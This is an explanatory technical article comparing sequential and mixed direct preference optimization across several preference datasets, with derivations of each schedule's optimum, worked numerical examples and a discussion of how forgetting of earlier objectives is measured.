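# Sequential versus mixed training on several preference datasets with direct preference optimization

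## Preference datasets, DPO and the two training schedules

Large language models usually learn from comparisons in one of the last stages of their training. People or another model pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this. Developers usually have several preference datasets, which may cover helpfulness, safety, honesty or style, each with its own prompts and criteria for the better response. They can run DPO on one dataset after another, which is sequential training, or shuffle all the datasets together and run DPO once, which is mixed training. Both schedules use the same data and loss function, but the resulting models can behave differently.

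### Preference pairs

Each example in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source implementation of DPO, gives a minimal example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen response "blue" and the rejected response "green". In real pairs, the responses are mostly whole answers, often at the end of a longer conversation. The labels are relative, so a chosen response can be bad if the rejected one was worse, and what counts as worse depends on the annotators' instructions.

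The practice of keeping separate datasets for separate goals owes much to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that introduced the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more *harmful* response. These harmlessness choices must be reversed before a model can learn harmlessness from them, so that the response the worker picked becomes the rejected one.

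The helpfulness dialogues also tend to get better as they go on, while the red-teaming dialogues tend to get worse, because each conversation continued from the response the worker had picked. Bai and colleagues believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to collect safety data differently.

The helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF conflict because of what each teaches in general, not because annotators gave opposite verdicts on the same responses. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a study of sequential DPO, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) checked the pairs they trained on from both halves and found no pair with a flipped label and less than 1% overlap in prompts. A model that has learned to avoid harm above all else may give safe but useless answers, while a model that has learned only to help will also help with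 harmful requests, such as planning a bank robbery.

### The four datasets

Four public datasets recur in research on training schedules, and HH-RLHF is the oldest. Its base portion has about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added more, nearly all about helpfulness. The labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

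*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) ranks each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a different response can win each ranking. The dataset has 166,800 preference annotations on 44,600 prompts, most of them machine-written to be dangerous in some way. Humans and an AI system jointly labelled the responses for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

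The other two datasets contain scores, from which a developer has to construct the pairs. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,681 prompts, most of them shared online by ChatGPT users, with two responses each. At least three human annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so "correctness" and "helpfulness" datasets drawn from these ratings would be nearly the same. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06.

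Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human annotators in *UltraFeedback*. They collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four responses together, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent across them.

The table shows how Bhandari and colleagues drew two objectives from each dataset.

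| Dataset | Two objectives | Source of the pairs | Training pairs per objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Separate conversations | Up to 9,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Separate rankings of response pairs | Up to 9,000 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | Same-prompt responses at least one point apart | 2,229 and 1,878 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | GPT-4's scores on each attribute | 7,000 |

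In the HelpSteer2 row, "verbosity" means that the more verbose response is the chosen one. Few developers would want this as a goal in itself, but it serves as a test of how two narrow attributes interact.

### From preferences to a loss

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

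$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response ("w" for winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change it.

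Before DPO, developers typically used the model in two steps. They fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from where it began. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both steps collapse into one. Their starting point was a known result about the best possible solution to the penalised problem:

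$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

In this notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model (a "policy") gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model against which the method measures change, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus the reference policy with its probabilities tilted towards high reward, and a small $\beta$ means a strong tilt. Solving for the reward gives

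$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is an expression in terms of two language models, the reference policy and the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. It gives each response an implicit reward, the scaled log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference policy's probability of that response:

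$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Write $m_i$ for the margin of pair number $i$ in a dataset of $N$ pairs. The DPO loss puts each margin through the logistic function, as the Bradley-Terry model does with the gap between hidden rewards, and averages the negative logarithms of the results:

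$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i)$$

There is no KL term in the formula; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, that constraint enters through the reference policy.

Numbers make this easier to follow. Take a pair for which the reference policy assigns the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −18, so that it favours the wrong one, and set $\beta$ to 0.3, the value that Bhandari and colleagues use. When training begins, the policy and the reference are the same model. Both implicit rewards are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$, as it would be for any other pair. Suppose that after some training the policy assigns −19 to the chosen response and −21 to the rejected one:

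- implicit reward of the chosen response: 0.3 × (−19 + 20) = 0.3
- implicit reward of the rejected response: 0.3 × (−21 + 18) = −0.9
- reward margin: 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2
- loss: −log σ(1.2) = −log 0.769 = 0.263

In this example, most of the gain comes from the rejected response becoming less likely, which according to Hugging Face is typical in practice. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one drops more.

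The margin also controls how strongly a pair affects the model's weights. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each pair contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to $\sigma$ of the negative margin. For the pair above, that factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.23 once the margin reaches 1.2. Pairs the model has already learned therefore change the weights less than pairs it still gets wrong. Without this factor, the model could degenerate.

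The reference policy is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, which has been trained to imitate good answers. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for their dialogue experiment, so they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses alone. They then ran DPO on HH-RLHF and, using GPT-4 as judge, found that it was the only computationally efficient method that beat the dataset's own chosen responses. HH-RLHF contains both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so this was in effect mixed training, although they evaluated helpfulness and reported no separate result for harm.

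### Two schedules

Suppose a developer has a starting model $\pi_0$ and two preference datasets, $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$. Sequential training goes like this:

1. Run DPO on $\mathcal{D}_1$, starting from $\pi_0$ and with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy. Call the result $\pi_1$.
2. Run DPO on $\mathcal{D}_2$, starting from $\pi_1$. Call the result $\pi_2$.
3. Carry on in the same way for any further datasets.

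Mixed training has a single run:

1. Decide how many pairs to take from each dataset. The share that each contributes is the mixing ratio.
2. Pool the pairs and shuffle them.
3. Run DPO once on the pool, starting from $\pi_0$ and with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy.

If nobody chooses a mixing ratio, the sizes of the pooled datasets determine it. For example, pooling 9,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF with the 2,229 verbosity pairs from HelpSteer2 gives verbosity a share of about 20%.

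*Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "mix" in a different sense. It tests its own method, a form of sequential DPO with an added term to protect earlier objectives, against a baseline called DPO-Mix. Each pair in its data has one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and DPO-Mix merges them into a single label that puts harmlessness first. When both responses are harmless, DPO-Mix picks the winner at random, discarding the helpfulness label even though using it would not compromise harmlessness. Pooling keeps both labels, even when they conflict, so results for DPO-Mix do not directly apply to mixed training on a shuffled pool.

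The second step above does not specify which model is the reference policy in the second stage of sequential training. The developer can reset the reference to $\pi_1$ or keep the original $\pi_0$. Bhandari and colleagues reset it at every stage, and Lou and colleagues likewise measure each round against the model from the round before. Hugging Face's library also resets it by default, because it uses the model's state before training starts unless the developer supplies another reference. The choice of reference determines whether the implicit KL constraint ties the second stage to a model that has learned the first objective or to one that has not.

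Both studies train LoRA adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this technique, which freezes the model's original weights and, for each selected weight matrix, trains only a pair of small matrices whose product is added to that matrix. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the adapter is about 1% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to save a copy after every stage.

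The main advantage of sequential training is that a developer can add an objective without starting again. If four datasets of 9,000 pairs each arrive one at a time, sequential training processes 36,000 pairs in total, while retraining from $\pi_0$ on the growing pool at each arrival processes 90,000. Sequential training is also the only option when the earlier data is unavailable. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed little about the preference data behind its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models beyond the amount, so anyone who runs DPO on a released chat model of this kind cannot pool their data with the data from earlier stages.

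The argument for mixed training is that every objective stays in the loss throughout. If training on other data moves the policy's log-probabilities for the pair in the worked example to −22 for the chosen response and −19 for the rejected one, the margin relative to $\pi_0$ falls to −0.3 and the pair's weight in the gradient rises from 0.23 to 0.57. A mixed run still samples similar pairs, and their larger weights now counteract the change more strongly. The second stage of a sequential run has no such pairs, so its loss doesn't directly measure the damage.

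Early evidence for pooling came from Bai and colleagues, who trained preference models to score responses. A model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, which was not obvious beforehand because the two kinds of data conflict. This is weaker evidence about DPO, where the same network must also write the responses, and Bai and colleagues did not try training on the two datasets in turn.

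## What each schedule would converge to in the ideal case

Suppose a developer had unlimited preference data and a model that could represent any policy, so that it could change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. DPO's optimum then has an exact formula. The end points below are derived algebraically from that formula, not from experiments. When a real model departs from this baseline, the cause must be limited data, imperfect training, or weights shared between prompts.

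### The optimum of each schedule

Take one prompt and two responses, A and B. If annotators prefer A with probability $p$, the average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the reward margin of A over B. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, which means $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, a quantity known as the logit of $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is exactly the gap between the hidden rewards of A and B. Rafailov and colleagues proved that some policy can always match the hidden rewards in this way, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The assumption of unlimited data matters here. If a pair has only one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and there is no finite optimum.

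Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the hidden rewards behind $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$. The first stage of sequential training gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{R_1/\beta}$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". If the developer then resets the reference policy to $\pi_1$, the second stage tilts $\pi_1$ in turn:

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{R_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(R_1+R_2)/\beta}$$

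The rewards add up, so the order of the stages makes no difference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, derives the same sum for any number of stages.

Adding rewards also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. The exponent $(R_1+R_2)/\beta$ equals the average of the two rewards divided by $\beta/2$, so two stages move the model as far as a single run on the averaged reward with half the $\beta$. A second pass over the same dataset would double that dataset's reward in the exponent, because change is measured from a new starting point each time the reference model is reset.

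If the developer keeps $\pi_0$ as the reference, the second stage has a different optimum. For every pair that $\mathcal{D}_2$ covers, the loss is lowest at $\pi_0\, e^{R_2/\beta}$, which does not depend on $R_1$. The first stage still sets the starting point for the second, which affects how long training takes but not the result on these pairs.

Mixed training has one loss and one reference, but the labels for a pair may come from both datasets. If a share $w$ of them comes from $\mathcal{D}_1$, the model fits the averaged probability

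$$\bar p = w\,\sigma(\Delta R_1) + (1-w)\,\sigma(\Delta R_2)$$

where $\Delta R_1$ and $\Delta R_2$ are the reward gaps between A and B. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analysed this kind of averaging for annotators who disagree with one another, and extended the analysis to DPO. Two datasets with different criteria are mathematically the same as two such annotators.

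### One pair under three schedules

Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's under the first objective and 1 lower under the second, so $\Delta R_1 = +2$ and $\Delta R_2 = -1$. A would then win 88% of comparisons in the first dataset and 27% in the second, or 57.5% in an equal mix of the two. The last column of the table shows how far the ratio of A's probability to B's moves from its value under $\pi_0$, with $\beta = 0.3$.

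| Schedule | Margin of A over B, relative to $\pi_0$ | Change in the ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, reference reset | 2 − 1 = +1 | 28 times higher |
| Sequential, original reference kept | −1 | 28 times lower |
| Mixed, equal shares | logit(0.575) ≈ +0.30 | 2.7 times higher |

The three schedules differ even in which response they favour. Reversing the stages would leave the first row at +1 but change the second to +2. In the third row, mixed training would favour B if less than about 38% of the labels came from the first dataset.

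With the reference reset, the margin falls from +2 after the first stage to +1 after the second. $R_1$ is still in the exponent with its full weight, and the margin falls only because the second objective conflicts with the first. A drop in the margin on an earlier objective therefore does not prove that a model has lost what it learned, even though a test of that objective would count the drop as forgetting.

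The mixed margin of 0.30 is also lower than 0.5, the average of the two reward gaps, because mixed training averages probabilities. The logistic function flattens out at large gaps, so a strong preference raises the mixed margin less than it would raise the average of the gaps.

This flattening causes a further complication when a prompt has three or more responses. If we add a response C, and the first objective favours B over C by 2 while the second favours C over B by 1, the averaged labels imply a margin of 0.30 for A over B and 0.30 for B over C. For A over C, the gaps are +4 and −2, so the averaged probability is 55% and the implied margin is only 0.20. No single reward can fit all three margins, since the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the other two. Dong and colleagues call the mismatch a cycle sum, here 0.40, and prove that a nonzero cycle sum sets a lower bound on the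 loss of any reward model that can tell the responses apart. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best compromise is a margin of about 0.17 for both A over B and B over C, and 0.34 for A over C. Mixed training therefore fits the average exactly for an isolated pair, but only approximately for a larger set of responses.

Real training runs also depart from the formula for sequential training. The visual hallucination paper trained a model in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and reset the reference model after each stage. If the stages only added their rewards, the reverse order would give the same model. But the easy-to-hard order ended with a sentence-level hallucination rate of 7.0% on a benchmark of 300 examples, while the hard-to-easy order ended at 12.3%. The easy-to-hard order with the original reference kept throughout gave 9.7%. All three stages had the same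 goal and the loss included extra terms for images, so these figures are weak evidence about conflicting objectives, but they show that order can matter even when the ideal optimum does not depend on it.

### Prompts that appear in only one dataset

The schedules disagree in the worked example because both datasets contain the same pair. If a prompt appears only in $\mathcal{D}_1$, the second stage of sequential training has no loss term for it. A model that can represent any policy therefore stays at $\pi_0\, e^{R_1/\beta}$ on that prompt, whichever reference the developer uses. Mixed training reaches the same policy there, because all the labels for the prompt come from $\mathcal{D}_1$. The mixing ratio changes how much the prompt contributes to the total loss, but not which policy minimizes that contribution.

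When the datasets share no prompts, every schedule can reach the same ideal policy, regardless of stage order, reference model or mixing ratio. That policy fully satisfies both objectives. HH-RLHF is close to this case because its helpfulness and harmlessness prompts hardly overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the two rankings can disagree about the same pair of responses.

Any interference between datasets with separate prompts must therefore come from shared parameters. A language model uses the same weights to answer a request for a recipe and a request for a weapon, so an update that improves one answer can alter the other. Developers sometimes want updates to carry over in this way, because it also lets the model generalise to new prompts.

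### Why the reference policy does not protect absent prompts

The second stage of DPO can cause such damage even when $\pi_1$ is its reference policy, because the loss compares the two models only on the responses in the current dataset. The model can drift from $\pi_1$ on any other prompt without increasing the loss.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tie to the reference policy is weak even for prompts in the current dataset. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over responses that the model generates during training. DPO generates none, so it restrains the model only on responses that the data covers. The proof uses three possible responses, and the reference policy gives probability only to the first two. A policy can fit the true rewards of those two almost perfectly while giving each slightly too little probability and putting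 the rest on the third, which makes its KL divergence from the reference infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be very large.

Song and colleagues also tested a remedy called HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the model during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. However, HyPO samples responses only to prompts in the current dataset, so in a second training stage the penalty would not cover prompts from the first unless the developer added them.

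### A proof that sequential training can fall short

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, gave a formal result about interference through shared parameters. They studied DPO on one dataset followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another, which has a single target response for each prompt. They scored a model by the weighted sum of its two losses, $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the DPO loss counts. The optimality gap is the difference between this score and the lowest score any model parameters could achieve.

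Their theorem has several premises:

- The probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top \phi}$, where $\theta$ holds the trainable weights and $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. This describes a language model exactly only if training is limited to its output layer.
- The features have bounded size.
- Both stages use the same number of gradient steps, $T$.

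Under these premises, there exist datasets for which the expected optimality gap stays above a positive constant however large $T$ becomes, for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't establish that typical datasets behave this way.

The proof constructs a case with a single trainable weight $\theta$, one preference pair and one SFT example. The two prompts are different, so no label contradicts another. Lowering $\theta$ makes the chosen response in the preference pair more likely, while raising it makes the SFT target more likely. The DPO stage therefore lowers $\theta$, and the SFT stage then raises it again. With equal weights on the two losses, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$, but a long enough sequential run ends with $\theta$ at zero or above, where the gap is always more than 0.25. The published proof works through only $\lambda = 0.5$, but the same case covers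 other values too, because $\theta$ keeps rising as the SFT stage gets longer.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues proposed two methods that switch between the objectives throughout training. One of them, ALRIGHT, takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT step otherwise, so on average its steps follow the gradient of the weighted sum. With the same kind of model and suitably small steps, its expected gap shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, for any datasets and any $\lambda$.

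MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is from the best value that separate training can reach, multiplies these distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and takes a step on the objective with the larger result. Finding those best values requires a separate training run on each objective beforehand. To save computation, the main experiments compared the two losses only every ten steps. The convergence theorem covers ALRIGHT but not MAXRIGHT.

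The largest experiment used LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, trained with 6,000 preference pairs from a version of HH-RLHF and 24,000 SFT examples written by GPT-4. "Mix" in the table means minimising the weighted sum directly, with both losses in every step. The win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Each range covers three settings of $\lambda$, or three ways of dividing four passes over the data between the sequential stages.

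| Method | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2–65.6 | 72.7–73.2 |
| Mix | 81.9–88.4 | 72.3–73.5 |
| ALRIGHT | 85.8–88.3 | 72.7–75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 83.8–86.6 | 72.4–74.2 |

The difference in win rate is large, while the differences on MMLU are small and inconsistent. But the sequential runs used SFT first and DPO second, the reverse of the order in the theorem. Because the preference stage came last, the low win rate can't be the result of later training erasing preferences. More likely, DPO damaged what the model had learned from GPT-4's detailed answers. For example, one sequentially trained model began its reply with "Lures for fish. And stuff." when asked what goes in a tackle box.

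A smaller experiment on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia did use the theorem's order. Sequential training favoured the SFT objective even when DPO had five times as many passes over the data. Mix avoided this bias but took over 50% longer to run, whereas ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT needed little more compute than sequential training.

### From SFT and DPO to two DPO stages

Most of that overhead would disappear with two preference datasets. Mix has it because DPO and SFT need different data formats and separate computations in every step. Two preference datasets share one format and one loss, so training on a shuffled pool adds no overhead per pair compared with training on either dataset alone. ALRIGHT would then be ordinary mixed training with each batch drawn from a single dataset and $\lambda$ as the mixing ratio. MAXRIGHT would be mixed training with a ratio that adapts to progress.

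Whether the theorem carries over depends on the reference policy. In the one-weight example, we can replace the SFT example with a preference pair whose chosen response is the old target. If the second stage keeps the original reference, the new DPO loss has the same shape as the SFT loss it replaced. A long second stage again moves $\theta$ far past any compromise, and the gap remains for every $\lambda$.

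The special construction is not necessary when the second stage runs to convergence, because that stage stops where its own loss is lowest. Unless the first loss is also lowest there, a small move would lower the weighted sum of the two losses, so a gap from the minimum of that sum must remain.

Resetting the reference before the second stage weakens the result. The second stage then starts with a margin of zero, as the first did, and in the one-weight example it moves $\theta$ back by the same distance, to its original value. If both losses are measured against the original reference, this value is the best compromise for equal weights, so the gap is zero. The gap is still 0.13 if one objective has three-quarters of the weight. The two moves also cancel only if the two pairs are equally sensitive to $\theta$. If one pair needs a larger change in $\theta$ to reach the same margin, a long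 run leaves a gap for every $\lambda$. Two DPO stages can therefore leave a lasting gap with either choice of reference, although a reset can avoid it in some cases where a fixed reference cannot.

The gap in practice may differ from the gap in the one-weight example. With one trainable weight, the two objectives must conflict, whereas a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has millions of weights and may be able to satisfy both. Even then, sequential training can miss a solution that satisfies both. In a two-weight illustration by Fernando and colleagues, some settings served both objectives well, and ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT came close to them, but sequential training did not. The one-weight example also gives each pair a single certain label, so both stages can increase their margins forever. Real preference data is noisy and real runs are short, which limits how far a second stage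 can move the model.

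## How forgetting of an earlier objective is measured

To test whether a second training stage has worsened performance on an earlier objective, researchers hold out some preference pairs from each dataset, save the model after every stage, and score each saved model on all the held-out pairs. The conclusion can depend on which score they use. In one run by Bhandari and colleagues, the margin on the earlier objective doubled while accuracy on it fell by ten percentage points.

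### Reward margin and relative accuracy

For a held-out pair $i$, let $g_\pi(i)$ be the gap between the two log-probabilities under a model $\pi$:

$$g_\pi(i) = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

The reward margin used for evaluation compares this gap with the gap under the original model $\pi_0$:

$$r_i = \beta\,\big[g_{\pi_\theta}(i) - g_{\pi_0}(i)\big]$$

Researchers usually report the average of $r_i$ over all held-out pairs. Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with half credit for ties:

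$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = 0]\Big)$$

The original model has a margin of 0 and a relative accuracy of 50% by construction, however good it is. A relative accuracy of 50% therefore means a trained model has improved on as many pairs as it has worsened on, not that it is guessing.

Relative accuracy also differs from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that well-known preference-trained models had ranking accuracies below 60% on common datasets. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference policy's wrong rankings by the point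 of lowest validation loss.

DPO rewards an increase in the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, whatever the gap's starting value. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, the trained model ranks the chosen response higher only once the loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.3$, that threshold is 0.44 for $c = 2$ but 0.0025 for $c = 20$. A model can therefore have a high relative accuracy and still give many rejected responses a higher probability than the chosen ones.

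### Why the evaluation reference stays fixed

Sequential training usually resets the reference policy at each stage, but evaluation should use the same reference throughout. In the first worked example, the pair's gap was −2 under $\pi_0$ and +2 after training. Suppose a second stage on other data lowers the gap to +1.

| Reference used for scoring | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
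| $\pi_0$ throughout | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The model at the start of each stage | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The pair has lost a quarter of its margin when measured against $\pi_0$. Its margin is negative when measured against the moving reference, so it counts as wrong even though the model keeps most of what it learned. The second row mixes the total gain since the start with the change since the last stage.

Hugging Face's trainer records average margins and accuracies relative to the reference model used in training. By default, these figures restart from zero at each stage, so a developer cannot join them into one curve.

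The change in average margin between two checkpoints is the same for any fixed reference policy, because the reference term cancels. Accuracy does depend on the reference, because it counts the pairs with a margin above zero and the reference term shifts each margin. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, used DPO models to pick the better of two responses. Dropping the reference policy from the calculation lowered their accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the training dataset.

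### Length-normalised margins and quartiles

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long responses tend to have lower values. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO, avoid this by dividing by the number of tokens. Bhandari and colleagues do the same when they look at individual pairs:

$$m_i = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

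Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and there is no reference policy. Suppose a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −120 and a rejected response of 50 tokens has −70. The rejected response is far more probable as a whole, but the chosen one has a higher average log-probability per token, at −1.2 against −1.4. If further training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, the gap between the totals grows from 50 to 55, while the length-normalised margin stays at 0.2. Chen and colleagues caution that accuracies based on per-token averages may mean little in practice, because nobody knows how to sample responses from a length-normalised likelihood.

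The change in a pair's margin between the two stages is

$$\Delta_i = m_i^{(1)} - m_i^{(2)}$$

so a positive value is a loss. To see where losses fall, Bhandari and colleagues sort the pairs by $m_i^{(1)}$, split them into four equal groups, and average $\Delta_i$ within each. Q1 contains the pairs with the lowest first-stage margins and Q4 those with the highest, which the paper treats as the pairs the model is most confident about. But without a reference policy, a high $m_i^{(1)}$ may be a preference that the original model already had. A loss in Q4 is therefore not necessarily a loss of something the first stage taught.

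### A case where margin and accuracy disagree

Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on the helpfulness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and then on the harmlessness pairs. They scored it on 1,000 held-out helpfulness pairs after each stage.

| Measure on helpfulness pairs | After helpfulness training | After harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward margin | 0.622 | 1.230 |
| Relative accuracy | 67.3% | 57.4% |

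Six invented pairs show how both can happen:

| Pair | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| B | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| C | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| D | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| E | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| F | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| **Average** | **+0.6** | **+1.2** |
| **Relative accuracy** | **67%** | **50%** |

The average margin doubles because pair A's margin rises by more than the net gain across all six pairs. Four of the six margins fall, D's to below zero, and the median drops from 0.8 to 0.2. One pair can shift the average by any amount, whereas accuracy counts each pair once and changes only when a margin crosses zero.

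Something similar probably happened in the real run. The harmlessness stage had a very strong effect, with a final average margin of 13.184 on its own held-out pairs. If the less helpful response in a helpfulness pair was also unsafe, harmlessness training could have greatly increased that pair's margin. A few such pairs would be enough to raise the average even if the margins of many ordinary pairs fell. Confirming this would take a histogram of the margins, not just the published averages.

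Bhandari and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage, which seems right. It means about 100 more pairs ended up below the original model than moved above it. Sampling error on each accuracy figure is only about 1.5 points, but the paper reports a single training run.

The length-normalised margins suggest milder forgetting. They rose for 51.3% of pairs and by 0.024 on average, with the largest gain in Q4. This is consistent with the accuracy figures because the measures have different baselines. A pair's margin can fall after the first stage and still be above the original model's, or rise and still be below it. The measures also treat length differently, since the reward margins are almost certainly based on whole responses. Per-token averages could hardly produce a margin of 13.

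### Summary scores for several stages

With more than two stages, researchers collect the scores in a matrix. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced this format for image classifiers, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, adapted it to preference training. Let $m_{k,j}$ be the score on objective $j$ after stage $k$, for $N$ objectives in all. An invented example with accuracies in per cent:

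| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (helpfulness) | 70 | 42 | 50 |
| After stage 2 (harmlessness) | 58 | 72 | 54 |
| After stage 3 (honesty) | 64 | 68 | 75 |

Last performance is the average of the bottom row:

$$\text{Last} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_{N,j} = \frac{64+68+75}{3} = 69$$

Average performance takes the mean over the objectives trained so far at each stage, and then averages those means:

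$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_{k,j} = \frac{70+65+69}{3} = 68$$

Backward transfer compares the final score on each earlier objective with its score just after its own stage:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\big(m_{N,j}-m_{j,j}\big) = \frac{(64-70)+(68-72)}{2} = -5$$

With two stages, backward transfer is a single difference. For the PKU-SafeRLHF run, it is −9.9 points measured by relative accuracy and +0.608 measured by reward margin.

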